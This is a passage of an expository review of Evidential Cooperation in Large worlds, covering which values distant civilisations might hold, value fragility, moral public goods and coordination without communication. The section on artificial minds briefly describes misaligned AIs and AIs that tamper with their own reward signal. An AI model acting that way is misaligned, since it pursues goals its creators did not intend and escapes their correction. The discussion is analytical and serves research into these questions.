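Near and far values might also turn out to be the same on reflection. You could argue that people who think abstractly are not really imagining the situation, and that they would correct their judgments about distant things if they could see the details. Oesterheld leaves this open. According to research he cites, abstract thinking makes people better at considering opposing interests but also makes them overconfident.

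### Do people want distant societies to be kinder?

The main study Oesterheld uses to find out people's far values is *Collective futures* (2013), in which Bain, Hornsey and colleagues asked 595 people across eight studies to imagine the year 2050 after a particular change. In the first study, the world had brought climate change under control. In the second, abortion laws were more relaxed, and in the third, marijuana was legal. In the other five, a religious group had become more powerful.

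Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in problems such as crime and inequality, and in development such as education and technology. They also rated what its people would be like and what they would value. The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' support for policies in the present.

Most participants expected a mixture of good and bad. They thought that a more atheist society would be less friendly but more competent, and that a society with legal marijuana would be less friendly and less competent. But only the belief that a change would make people warmer and more moral, which the researchers call benevolence, reliably correlated with support for it. Expectations about social problems, economic growth or technology correlated with support in only a few scenarios, or in none.

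If far values are generally like this, many agents want distant places to have good people, not only well-off people. Oesterheld knows of no explicit discussion of this view among moral philosophers. A utilitarian who took part in ECL would have to change her priorities quite a lot to serve these values.

The result could have several other explanations. People who already like a policy may expect it to produce nicer people because they like it. Participants also weren't asked how happy the future society would be overall, so they may have cared about benevolence because they thought kinder societies are happier. In *What About The Future Matters?*, Hanson suggests, more cynically, that people say they care about niceness in the distant future to reassure their associates that they support good norms. If he is right, we can't infer from the answers what people would do with real resources.

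Benevolence also means different things to different people. Oesterheld gives the example of a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim, who would probably both like the future to be more moral but would disagree about what that involves. If we knew that aliens want people to be good, we would still need to know what they consider good before we could know what to do for them.

Oesterheld mentions four other papers, from 2012 and 2015, that found something similar for other policies. Bain is an author of three of them, so only one came from a separate team. Because results in social psychology often fail to replicate, Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration of what we could learn and doesn't recommend acting on it. *What could be?*, a later study of imagined utopias, also treats concern for the greater good as something that may distinguish the visions that lead people to support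 social change. It addresses a related question and doesn't repeat the original experiments.

The study gives us some reason to think that people care about the character of future strangers. But the participants were imagining their own society within a few decades, when many of them would still be alive. Even a perfect replication wouldn't show whether people feel the same about a species they will never meet, or whether that species feels the same about us.

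### What evolution would favour elsewhere

On conventional views of physics, almost every agent in the universe either evolved or descends from something that did, so we can ask which values natural selection would favour on any planet. The most promising candidate is reciprocity, the tendency to help those who help you.

In the standard model, two animals meet repeatedly. At each meeting, either can give up *c* so that the other gains *b*, and the probability that they will meet again is always *w*. Reciprocators help at the first meeting and then do whatever their partner did last time. Two reciprocators can each expect to gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) over the whole relationship. A cheat who never helps gains *b* at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. A population of reciprocators can therefore keep out cheats when

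*wb* > *c*

If help is worth three times as much to the recipient as what the helper gives up, the animals need only a one in three chance of meeting again. This would hold on any planet, provided the animals can recognise one another and remember what happened. A species without these abilities is unlikely to build a civilisation. Oesterheld similarly argues that grudges are useful only to social animals with good memories.

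However, reciprocity is mainly a near value. Selection favours helping partners who can return the favour, but wishing distant strangers well gives an animal no reproductive advantage. For reciprocity to become a far value, agents have to extend it themselves. They might adopt a general rule that decent people deserve to get what they want, or follow a philosophical argument to its conclusion. Humans have sometimes done both. It's much harder to show that evolution makes this extension likely than that it makes reciprocity likely.

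#### How many samples are sixty societies?

Human cultures give us a partial test. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Austin Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 such judgments, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception was Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly, because it showed that they weren't afraid of anyone.

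Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry added another 196 societies in *Moral universals* (2024), using software to count morally relevant words instead of having people read the accounts. They too found most of the seven values in most societies.

These are impressive numbers, but the societies are not independent samples. Neighbouring cultures copy each other, which Curry and his colleagues tried to allow for by using societies from many different parts of the world. A bigger problem is that all humans have the same ancestors and much the same brains. If the correlation between any two societies' values is *r*, then *n* societies are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones for the purpose of estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.1, 60 societies are worth about 9 independent ones, and 256 are worth about 10. With a correlation of 0.5, both are worth about 2. (The correlations are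 only illustrations.)

Human societies give us many partly independent tests of whether culture easily overrides people's approval of cooperation, and it seems not to. But they all belong to one species, so studying more of them won't give us a second sample for estimating how many intelligent species approve of cooperation. Other social animals on Earth are somewhat more independent, since our common ancestors with them are much older than those all humans share, but we can't ask them what they want to happen on other planets.

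Most of the seven values are also near values. An alien who wants her own family helped and her own chief obeyed has the same kind of morality as a human, but we could benefit her only if she also wanted people elsewhere to treat their families well. Bain and his colleagues seem to have found this sort of preference.

Cultural evolution is harder to predict than natural selection. In a comment on a post by Buhler, Will Aldred sketches a model that starts by treating all possible values as equally likely, then applies one selection process after another. Natural selection predictably favours values that help organisms reproduce, but Aldred finds it less clear what cultural evolution favours. We can make only a few predictions, about traits that accompany superrational reasoning, such as a taste for abstract argument, and they don't answer most questions about values.

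#### Suffering as a candidate

Finnveden suggests that concern about suffering might also be common. Some people think that a good future would have to get many specifically human things right, whereas suffering is enough to make a future bad. If they are correct, many more aliens may share our concern about suffering than share our idea of a good life. Suppose that ten times as many share the concern, but that our decisions are only half as strongly correlated with theirs as with those of aliens who share our idea of a good life. ECL would then increase the value of reducing suffering fivefold relative to the value of creating the kind of future we prefer.

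Finnveden says he has thought about this less than about the other implications he lists. Evolutionary reasoning supports only part of the argument. Most animals that move around probably need something like pain to keep them from injuring themselves, so it would be surprising if aliens didn't mind their own suffering. But the argument also requires them to mind the suffering of strangers, and the need to avoid injury doesn't explain why they would.

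#### Putting a number on the overlap

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden estimates how much a typical evolved civilisation's values overlap with his own, leaving out civilisations that care only about their own surroundings. He thinks there is a one in three chance that on reflection he will have fairly simple values, such as wanting there to be pleasure, and that a third of evolved civilisations would then agree with him. Otherwise, he thinks his values will be complicated, and he would care 10% as much about benefits to a distant civilisation as about benefits to his own values. The average overlap is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or about 18%.

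Without ECL, then, a benefit to a random evolved civilisation is worth 0.18 times as much to him as an equal benefit to his own values. With ECL, he also has to consider what similar choices by others would do for him. If *f* is the overlap, and our choices are *R* times as strongly correlated with those of agents who share our values as with those of agents who don't, the benefit is worth

*f* + (1 − *f*)/*R*

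Finnveden guesses that *R* is 3, which makes the benefit worth about 0.45, or 2.5 times as much as without ECL. He calls his numbers terrible, and suspects that with more thought he would estimate an increase of between 1.5 and 10 times.

Even if the numbers are bad, the formula shows which guess matters more. If the overlap were 5%, the benefit would be worth 0.37, and if it were 50%, it would be worth 0.67. A tenfold difference in the overlap changes the answer by less than a factor of two. But if *R* were 30 instead of 3, with the overlap still at 18%, the benefit would be worth only 0.21. In this model, finding out whose decisions are correlated with ours would be more useful than finding out how similar our values are to aliens' values. However, the model assumes that we can produce something a random civilisation wants, so it leaves out the main reason to learn that civilisation's values.

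### Which civilisations last and spread

Many civilisations may evolve and then disappear before they do much. In *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, Oesterheld starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens even though our galaxy has so many old planets. One possible answer is Hanson's Great Filter, a step between lifeless planet and space-faring civilisation that very few planets get past.

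An early hard step, such as the origin of cells, makes civilisations rare but doesn't affect their values. A late one can change the mix of values. Suppose peaceful and warlike civilisations start out equally common, and 50% of the peaceful ones survive the invention of nuclear weapons, compared with 10% of the warlike ones. Five out of six survivors will then be peaceful.

Other late filters would favour other traits. If civilisations mostly die from climate change or dangerous technology, the survivors will tend to be careful and good at coordinating. If most never leave their home planet, the adventurous ones will have the most influence. Asteroids would strike civilisations regardless of their traits. Some disasters could also change a civilisation's values without destroying it.

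Oesterheld presents these as speculative examples that shouldn't much influence our actions without further study. We don't know where the filter is, and we would also expect an empty sky if life hardly ever begins. Nor can we infer much about a civilisation's values from a trait like peacefulness. A civilisation might be at peace because it is democratic, because it has a world government or because everyone fears everyone else's weapons, and these causes would probably go with very different ideas of what is good.

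Agents in a civilisation that is about to destroy itself may reason as we do and care about distant places, so they still count as possible cooperators. But their values get less weight because they won't be able to do much for anyone. How much less depends on how agents agree on a compromise.

#### Grabby values

Selection may continue when civilisations begin to settle space, as Buhler argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023). He calls values grabby if they encourage expansion. Agents who want to spread for its own sake will probably settle more planets than agents who see settlement as pollution. Over time, agents with grabby values should therefore control more resources than agents with other values.

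Selection could happen between civilisations or within one. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation matters much more, unless the civilisation fixes its values early on. He quotes Hanson's argument that colonists at the front of an expanding wave would come to value whatever keeps them there. Hanson also thinks that people today are unusually free to believe and value almost anything, and Buhler expects this freedom to disappear in a civilisation under pressure to expand.

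Buhler thinks the best counterargument is that agents with all sorts of values have a reason to expand first and pursue their goals later. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares agents who want as many people as possible to lead rich and happy lives with agents who want only to expand. The first group needs planets too, so it should expand nearly as fast. If most value systems are like this, selection will only slightly favor some over others. Buhler thinks the basic thesis is trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is.

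A commenter on his post points out that the answer may depend on how fast anyone can travel. The space a civilisation can reach in a given time grows with the cube of its speed. One expanding at 99% of the speed of light gets about a third more space than one expanding at 90%, and almost eight times as much as one expanding at 50%. (This ignores neighbours and the expansion of the universe.) If even slightly grabby civilisations can travel at close to the speed of light, being grabbier gains them very little.

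Another commenter argues from the one civilisation we can observe, where the people competing to control advanced AI seem grabbier than average, but not drastically so. The commenter concludes that selection within civilisations is fairly weak and selection between them extremely weak. Buhler replies that the real contest won't start until people begin racing to settle space. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later review of such races and filters, argues for stronger selection. It describes a series of nearly winner-takes-all contests, which should make us expect a narrower range of values among those who shape space-faring civilisations.

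Buhler suspects that the most powerful civilisations won't care much about suffering, because this concern could slow them down. If so, Finnveden's candidate for a universal value might be common among young civilisations and rare among those that control the most space. Our decisions are presumably more strongly correlated with those of agents in young civilisations, who are in a position like ours, but older civilisations have more to offer. Agents that want only to expand would be poor trading partners anyway, because all we could give them is territory, which everyone else wants too.

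### Copied minds

Evolved organisms may not stay in charge of the civilisations they build. They might lose control to whole brain emulations, which are computer programs made by scanning brains. Hanson, who wrote a book about these programs, calls them ems. Ems would be easy to copy and might run much faster than biological brains, so they could soon outnumber and outcompete the species they came from.

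In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld argues that whole brain emulations (ems) would probably take non-causal decision theories more seriously than humans do. Humans can only imagine playing games against copies of themselves, but an em could be copied 19 times and all 20 could play the donation game. Ems would often deal with recent copies of themselves, and those who learned to use the correlation between their decisions would do better. If some civilisations go through an era of ems, a large share of all superrational reasoners could be ems.

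Distant agents might have different values from ours because of how they came to exist. In Hanson's account, an em (an emulated human mind) who gets a job makes a copy of herself to do it, and the copy often ends when the job does. The ems who leave the most copies would be those who think a short life of hard work is worth living and don't mind much when one copy ends. They might come to think that the clan of copies is what matters morally, as some people today care more about the survival of a species than about individual animals.

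This kind of reasoning can support opposite conclusions. Oesterheld suggests that ems would care more about animals than humans do, because they wouldn't eat animals or test drugs on them and so would have no need to justify doing so. But he also reports Hanson's argument that ems would be poor and would return to the values of traditional farmers, who were less troubled by violence towards animals. Both arguments sound reasonable, and we can't tell which effect would be stronger. Oesterheld thinks arguments like these should shift our probabilities by single percentage points at most.

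### Artificial minds

The other possibility is AI that doesn't copy any brain. Oesterheld expects that many long-lasting civilisations will eventually create artificial superintelligence. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise presumes that whoever has the most influence over the universe as a whole has superintelligent AI, unless they are supernatural.

Even so, most values in the universe may not be alien to evolved species. An AI that does what its creators intended has their values, so we can count it together with them. Misaligned AIs have values very different from what their creators intended, but Finnveden doesn't expect them to control many more civilisations than evolved species and the AIs that share their values do.

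A misaligned AI's values depend on how it became misaligned. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld says that an AI's values come partly from its creators' values and partly from what the creators were technically able to build. Because the values of evolved species are complicated, many AIs might end up with a simple approximation of them. Others might learn to tamper with their own reward signal and lose interest in everything else, which would rule them out as trading partners. He thinks we know too little about how to control AI to say more.

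Aldred expects the values of misaligned AIs to be spread more evenly across possible values than those of evolved species, because the failure to control an AI undoes some of the earlier selection for particular values. If he is right, misaligned AIs could make up half of all civilisations and still have no single value common enough to be worth serving. We would learn little more by measuring the values of today's AI systems, because people trained them on human writing, which makes them another product of the one civilisation we already know about.

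Serving distant AIs makes sense only if their decisions are correlated with ours. Oesterheld accepts that the correlation may be much weaker than with evolved minds, because designed minds work differently. A superintelligence might also work out exactly how often humans cooperate, in which case it would learn nothing new about us from its own choice. He replies that an AI will probably think about superrationality before it knows this, and that it would then do best to commit to cooperating. On balance, he thinks we should try to cooperate with AIs.

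Finnveden is less sure, and finds the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved species, because the AIs' minds and the decisions they face are probably less like ours. He also expects the two groups to be similar in size, so he concludes that including AIs would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations in general.

He also considers whether we could benefit distant misaligned AIs in particular. If our own AI turned out to be misaligned, they would be better off if it had values they approved of, so we could try to build AI with this in mind. But he finds it very difficult to work out which changes would be good and which bad. A simpler option he lists is to make sure that our AI, whatever else it wants, doesn't become spiteful or unwilling to compromise. This would benefit most agents who had to deal with it, and we wouldn't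 have to know what they valued.

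## How precise a guess about others' values has to be

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says he thinks several parts of human values are indispensable, so a future that lacks just one of them may be worth almost nothing. If the same is true of a distant species' values, an account of those values could be right on nearly every point and still be useless to anyone who wanted to help that species.

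Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values except our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It settles on a single excellent experience and replays it forever. He also imagines a mind that wants all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It keeps feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without ever doing either. He thinks that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that all of them would.

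We can express the claim as a difference between averaging and multiplying, though Yudkowsky doesn't put it this way. Suppose a value system has ten parts, and we score a society from 0 to 1 on each. A society that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the rest is worth 0.9 if we average the scores and 0 if we multiply them. A society that scores 0.5 on every part is worth 0.5 if we average and less than 0.001 if we multiply.

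If the values of other evolved species are fragile too, help at a distance looks hopeless. Suppose a helper has an independent 80% chance of getting each part right. She would get every part right about 11% of the time if there were ten parts, but only about 0.12% of the time if there were thirty. With thirty parts, a fully right guess would have to do over 800 times as much good as she could have done for herself to make up for the wrong guesses. If the values of the parts added up instead, she would deliver 80% of the possible value on average, however many parts there were.

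Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* reaches the related conclusion that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best we could achieve. The other futures need not all be barren, according to a comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*. Even without any harm or pain, for example, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

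This is reassuring about life in an imperfect future, but less so about the trade. Suppose a helper makes her region a thousandth as good as it could be by an alien's standards. If the two have equally fussy values, this is a good trade only if she gives up less than a thousandth of what the region could be worth to her.

### Why a flawed attempt can still help

Oesterheld accepts that human values are somewhat fragile, but he points out that this leaves open how fragile they are. He thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates. A world of endlessly repeated happiness may be boring, but it is much better than a world full of suffering and wrongdoing with nothing good to make up for them.

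Suppose an alien would score our region at −100 if it were full of suffering, 0 if it were empty, and 100 if everything in it were right. A helper who prevents the suffering but gets everything else wrong still raises the score from −100 to 0, which is half of the possible gain.

Oesterheld concedes that his own values may be influencing him here, since he cares mainly about welfare and especially about preventing suffering. His reply also depends on what the region would otherwise have been like. If the alien would have found it merely dull, replacing it with something else the alien finds dull achieves nothing.

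He also thinks that building an AI with human values is a different problem from helping distant agents. The main difficulty with an AI is making it care about our values, because it could understand them perfectly and still be indifferent. Someone who takes part in ECL already wants to help distant agents and only lacks knowledge of what they value.

A helper with good intentions still doesn't know what is missing from her list, but her intentions may change how she acts on it. The mind that replays one experience forever treats its list as complete. A helper who knows that hers is incomplete can avoid such extremes. For instance, she could create many different kinds of society and let their inhabitants change them, which would probably include some things she didn't know anyone wanted. But she will never hear from the agents she is trying to help, whereas the designers of an AI can ask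 people what they think of the result.

Oesterheld adds that far values are probably less fragile than near ones, because people think about distant societies more abstractly and may not mind if some of the details are wrong. But this may be only because they haven't pictured the details. Someone who approves of "a happy civilisation" in the abstract might be horrified to learn that its members have the same happy experience every day.

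### Separate clusters or one compact region

The designers of an AI usually want it to have the values of one particular species or group. A cooperator has an easier task, because her help only has to suit a good number of the correlated agents, no matter which ones. How much easier her task is depends on how value systems are distributed.

Oesterheld pictures a map on which similar value systems lie close together. The systems that agents hold might form small clusters, separated by systems that hardly anyone holds, such as wanting as many paperclips as possible. If values are fragile, a helper who narrowly misses a cluster benefits nobody. The systems that agents hold might instead fill one compact region, where a helper who misses her target benefits someone else with slightly different values. He drew both maps as illustrations, and neither is based on data.

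A numerical example, which is not his, shows how much this matters. Suppose the map is a line with positions from 1 to 1,000, and a gift benefits only agents within 2 positions of where it lands. One universe has ten clusters, at positions 50, 150, 250 and so on, each with 10% of the agents. In the other, the agents are spread evenly over positions 501 to 600. You aim your gift at position 550.

| | Ten separate clusters | One compact region |
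|---|---|---|
| The gift lands on 550 | Benefits 10% of agents | Benefits 5% of agents |
| The gift lands on 557 | Benefits nobody | Benefits 5% of agents |
| How much a gift must be worth, if errors range up to 10 positions | 4.2 times what you give up | As much as you give up |

For the last row, suppose that all the agents are fully correlated and choose their targets at random from the population. Each error from 10 positions too low to 10 too high is equally likely. Only 5 of these 21 errors are small enough for the gift to reach a cluster, so a gift must be worth 21/5, or 4.2, times what the helper gives up. In the compact region, you lose some gifts meant for you but receive just as many meant for your neighbours, so errors make no difference except to agents near the edge.

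The difference between the two universes grows if helpers can be wrong about more than one question. If they make errors of this size on three independent questions, a gift in the clustered universe has to be worth 74 times what the helper gives up, while a gift in the compact universe still only has to be worth more than what she gives up. But this assumes that helpers choose their targets at random. If they all aimed for the middle because it seemed safest, agents with unusual values would get nothing.

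#### What would tell the two apart

Human values look somewhat clustered. Oesterheld observes that many people accept most of the moral teachings of the Quran, and many accept most of those of the Bible, but far fewer accept a mixture of the two. Still, some people hold values that fall between those of different religions, nations or political camps.

He also thinks the clusters are partly accidents of history. If history had gone a little differently, the Bible might have included a command to fast during Ramadan. In a large enough universe, each of these variations exists in some civilisation, and he sees no reason to think they are rarer than the combinations we know.

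If he is right, values could be clustered on every planet and still fill a compact region overall. Suppose each planet has three clusters, placed at random among 100 possible positions. Each planet then has 97 empty positions, but across a thousand planets, every position has a cluster on about 30 of them. Values would be clustered across the universe only if the same combinations kept turning up on different planets.

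The most useful evidence would come from societies that developed separately. If the peoples of the Americas before Columbus combined their moral views in much the same ways as Europeans and Asians did, this would suggest that something draws cultures towards a few combinations. Finding combinations that fell between those of the Old World would instead suggest that the Old World ones are accidents. It would also help to know whether people who grow up between two traditions keep a stable mixture of both or tend to adopt one. Like other evidence from human societies, though, all of this would come from a single species.

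The size of a tolerable error matters as much as the shape of the map, and researchers could study it directly. They could describe societies that each lack one thing people care about, and ask people how much worse each society is without it. If most people thought a society without novelty was nearly worthless, this would support Yudkowsky. If they thought it was about a tenth worse, a rough guess would usually be good enough.

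### What agents want now, and what they would want on reflection

Even a precise guess can be about the wrong values. An agent may want something now that she would stop wanting if she knew more or thought about it for longer. Idealising her values means replacing them with the ones she would have after such improvements. A thirsty woman who wants to drink water she doesn't know is poisoned is an easy case, because a single fact would change her mind.

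Other cases are harder. Most people find eating meat acceptable, but Oesterheld thinks some of them would change their minds if they knew more about slaughterhouses or about how similar animal minds are to ours. It isn't obvious that reducing meat consumption does these people a favour, and it is even less obvious for those who would change their minds only after hearing a moral argument, which might give them no new facts.

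Some arguments are little more than tricks. Oesterheld imagines a scripture that hypnotises and brainwashes its readers, and nobody would want others to use it to idealise their values. The order of the arguments can matter too. In a study he cites by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, even professional philosophers judged thought experiments differently depending on which they saw first. If someone settles on a view early and then resists further arguments, there may be several views she could reach on reflection, and no fact about which is hers.

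These problems can make the helper's task easier or harder. She has less to find out if reflection leads agents with different starting points to similar conclusions. But if the conclusions depend on accidents such as the order in which an agent hears the arguments, she has to predict how each agent would reflect as well as what it wants today.

Oesterheld calls the mistake of using ECL to justify what you already wanted to do "superrationalizing". If you assume that everyone's idealised values match yours, you will serve only your own values and call it cooperation. Your choice is then evidence that agents elsewhere are making the same assumption about you, so nobody gains anything. If you make this mistake about half of the agents you mean to help, about half of your help goes to your own values, and you should expect to lose about half of the help that others would have given you.

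His remedy is to idealise others' values only in ways they would accept, but this requires knowing even more about them. A less demanding option is to encourage moral reflection here without trying to predict where it will lead. Oesterheld guesses that far more agents want people to act on well-considered values than on unconsidered ones. For example, he is unsure how much insect suffering matters, so he would benefit if more people thought about it.

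But he notes that many people favour open debate partly because they expect their own side to win, and they can't all be right. Some of them might stop favouring it if they found out where it would lead. Debate can also push people further apart, and it might move the values of people here away from those of distant cooperators.

Oesterheld does think we can ignore whether a preference counts as moral. He would like distant civilisations to be fascinating and beautiful as well as happy, but doesn't regard the first two wishes as moral. They still guide his choices just as his moral views do, so he wants other cooperators to take them into account. He should therefore take the other cooperators' non-moral preferences into account too.

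### Concerns that many agents share

A helper needs to know much less if she can find something nearly everyone wants. Suppose there are *n* fully correlated agents, each with one unit of resources. Each puts a weight of 0.9 on a private good, such as monuments to her own ancestors, and 0.1 on a shared good, such as relieving pain. Returns are linear, so a second unit spent on either good does as much as the first.

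If everyone spends her unit on private goods, each agent gets 0.9, because other people's monuments mean nothing to her. If everyone spends it on the shared good, each agent gets 0.1 from every unit spent, or 0.1*n* in total. The two are equal with nine agents, and with more than nine, everyone gains if all of them switch to the shared good. With a hundred agents, each gets 10 instead of 0.9. None of them has to know anything about the private goods that make up nine tenths of what the others care about.

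The shared good can be fragile too, because people may use the same word for different things. Oesterheld mentions fairness, which leads some people to oppose inequalities of wealth and others to oppose redistribution. Suppose each other agent's version of the shared good has only a 1% chance of being close enough to yours, and is otherwise worth nothing to you. You then get 0.1 from your own spending and an average of 0.001 from each of the others. You still gain from the switch if there are more than 801 agents.

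#### Moral public goods

Forethought makes a general version of this argument in its 2026 paper on moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. The idea goes back at least to 1962, when the economist Milton Friedman wrote that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but not without that assurance.

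In Forethought's example, a million galaxy owners each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the civilisations that everyone values. If they all create civilisations instead of simulations, each gets a million times as much of what everyone values as they could have created alone, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

Trade without a shared good offers much less to people with linear values. Forethought imagines one person who cares only about pleasure and another who cares only about freedom, each with a galaxy. At best, they could find a society that was almost ideal by both standards and create it in both galaxies, which would give each of them about twice as much value as before. To get a hundred times as much, each would need a hundred partners and a society that was almost ideal by a hundred different standards. Such a society probably isn't possible, and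 designing it would take detailed knowledge of all hundred value systems.

Ordinary agreements to contribute to a shared good tend to fail because everyone prefers to let the others contribute. Forethought argues that ECL removes this temptation, since you can't expect correlated agents to contribute if you don't. The argument applies even to a dictator who controls everything on Earth, because she still has many potential partners elsewhere.

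Whether a particular agent should switch depends on a ratio:

number of correlated agents who share her concern for the shared good / number of correlated agents who share her private concerns

If she values the private good N times as much as the alternative, she should switch when this ratio is greater than N. (A more exact version would weight each agent by how strongly its decision is correlated with hers.) If her private concerns are purely selfish, Forethought thinks the ratio could be more than 10³⁰, since nobody else wants *her* to be rich.

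But many private concerns aren't selfish in this way. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, you should switch only if more than nine times as many correlated agents share the other concern as share your private one. If all of them share the other concern and one in twenty shares your private one, the ratio is 20 and you should switch. If one in five shares your private concern, the ratio is 5 and you shouldn't, even if there are trillions of agents. DiGiovanni's suspicion that we are correlated mainly with agents like ourselves therefore matters here too. Forethought reports that the paper's authors disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are linked, and so about how large the gains are.

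The argument also works only if values are partly shared. Agents gain nothing by switching to a shared good if they have none, or if they all want exactly the same things and are already creating them. When values partly overlap, the best good for an agent to produce may not be the one most widely valued. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone. She would do better to cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with all ten billion people, because she would have a tenth as many partners, but they would be producing something worth a hundred times as much to her. To choose a narrower group like this, agents need to know more about one another than they would to produce what everyone wants.

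#### When shared concerns don't help

Some agents may have no shared concerns. If such an agent is part of the compromise, she gives up her private good and gets nothing she wants in return. Oesterheld accepts that the compromise is bad for her.

Other concerns are common but also have many opponents. Suppose that 60% of agents give a weight of 0.1 to some cause and the other 40% want its opposite equally strongly. If everyone spends their resources on their own side, each supporter gets 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) × *n*, or 0.02*n*. Supporters gain if there are more than 45 agents, but each opponent loses as much as each supporter receives, so this is a contest rather than a trade. If the two sides are equally large, supporters get nothing, however many agents there are.

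Forethought doesn't expect this to be usual, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But it worries that people might agree to create something worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers. An outsider who didn't share that aim might wish they had spent the resources on themselves.

Diminishing returns can also protect private concerns. Oesterheld suggests that most people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. They will refuse to go below that threshold for a shared good, but may give generously once above it.

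Forethought thinks most of us today always spend a fixed fraction of our resources on moral causes. People who learn that some charities do far more good than they thought rarely start giving away a much larger share of their income. For them, ECL would mean that the same spending achieves more of the shared good, but it wouldn't make them spend more on it.

Logarithmic returns lead to a similar result. Suppose fully correlated agents have logarithmic returns to both goods, with a weight of 0.9 on the private good and 0.1 on the shared good. Each agent should then spend 90% on her private good and 10% on the shared good, whether there are ten agents or a billion. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The agents still benefit from one another's 10%, but unlike agents with linear returns, they never give up their private goods.

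Forethought offers some reasons to expect extremely rich people to have linear values, and everyone might be extremely rich after the development of superintelligent AI. They would quickly have enough of anything that has diminishing returns, and would spend the rest on things that don't. Another reason is that what any one person can add is tiny compared with everything good in the universe, so even if additional good things matter less as the total grows, their value is almost linear over the range one person can affect.

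The second reason seems weaker for someone who takes part in ECL. She has to consider the combined actions of all the correlated agents, which may not be a small part of the total if there are enough of them.

### Values that leave no room for trade

Some agents are impossible to help even if you know exactly what they want. Oesterheld's Namuhs, for example, care only about a species that can't exist here. In his story, a trustworthy scientist tells you all about their values, but even a perfect simulation of a Namuh wouldn't count.

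Ordinary favouritism towards one's own species is much less rigid. Most people who put humans first still care about cats and dogs. Others think that only conscious beings matter and that few species are conscious. Aliens who held that view would care about us if we met their standard. The Namuhs may get some help from agents who live under suitable laws of physics. If the Namuhs learn that nobody can help them, though, they have less reason to cooperate, which makes them less useful to everyone else.

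The superb mathematicians in Oesterheld's example are hard to help for a different reason. They want interesting theorems, not facts like the three-billionth digit of π, and only the first proof of a theorem anywhere in the universe counts. We know that much about their values, but we don't know which theorems they have already proved.

Having many cooperators doesn't help much here. If a million civilisations that reason alike all tried to prove something for the mathematicians, many of them would probably choose the same theorem, and all but one of those proofs would be worthless. If each civilisation relieved some suffering instead, they would all do some good.

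#### Paperclips and staples

The paperclip queen and the staple king could easily help each other, but they would have no reason to, even if they knew each other's values perfectly. Each has a hundred tons of steel, and if each spent half of it on the other's product, the universe would have as many paperclips and staples as before.

In another version of Oesterheld's story, the monarchs become more efficient as they produce more. Suppose, for illustration, that *x* tons of steel make *x*²/100 crates of either product. A monarch with 100 tons can make 100 crates of one product or, by splitting her steel equally, 25 crates of each. If both monarchs split their steel, they make 50 crates of each product in total, but they could have made 100 of each by specialising in different products. Trying to serve both value systems therefore leaves both monarchs worse off than if they had ignored ECL.

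Agents can also cooperate by specialising. Oesterheld imagines agents who all want several things, such as knowledge, fun, happiness and technology. Suppose there are four of them, with the same formula for production, and each wants as much as possible of whichever good is scarcest in the universe. If each divides her hundred tons equally between the four goods, she makes 6.25 crates of each, for a total of 25 crates of each. If each makes a different good, the total is 100 crates of each.

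Ignorance gives agents another reason to concentrate on their own goals. If the queen doesn't know exactly what kind of staples the king wants, she will waste some of the steel she uses for him, whereas he knows what he wants and will waste none. We are in a similar position, since we know much more about what other humans want than what distant agents want. If two agents are equally good at everything else, each should serve the values she understands best.

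Oesterheld still doesn't expect cooperators in our position to concentrate only on their own goals. Whatever they ultimately want, most will start by acquiring money and political influence, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who has spent years acquiring them for her own cause can use them just as well for another. He concludes that agents are rarely much better at serving their own values than at serving other people's.

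## Whether agents reasoning separately would settle on the same compromise

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat live in separate houses, and each has baked a different cake. They are tired of their own flavours and would like some of the others'. They can leave cake on each other's doorsteps but can't talk beforehand, and all three know exactly what the others want. They could each send half a cake clockwise (Ann to Ben, Ben to Cat and Cat to Ann), or they could each send half anticlockwise. Either plan is better for everyone than eating only their own cake. But if Ann and Cat send theirs clockwise and Ben sends his anticlockwise, Ann gets two halves and Cat gets nothing, although she has given half of hers away. If they each choose a direction by tossing a coin, there is a 75% chance that someone gives away half a cake and gets nothing back.

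Agents in ECL could have the same problem even if they knew how every value system was distributed. Many compromises would benefit all of them, and they would have to choose the same one without talking.

Ann, Ben and Cat can solve their problem by cutting each cake into three equal pieces and sending one to each of the others. They don't have to choose a direction, and they each enjoy the result more. If their enjoyment of each flavour is the square root of how much they get, each of them gets 1 from eating only their own cake, 1.41 from a swap in either direction and 1.73 from sharing with everyone. Game theorists call an option like this a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. People can choose it without communicating because they expect each other to notice it.

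It stands out because the three are in identical positions. If Ann's cake were twice as big, she might send each of the others a third of it, or a slice the same size as the ones they send. Agents in ECL differ from one another in many more ways than this.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

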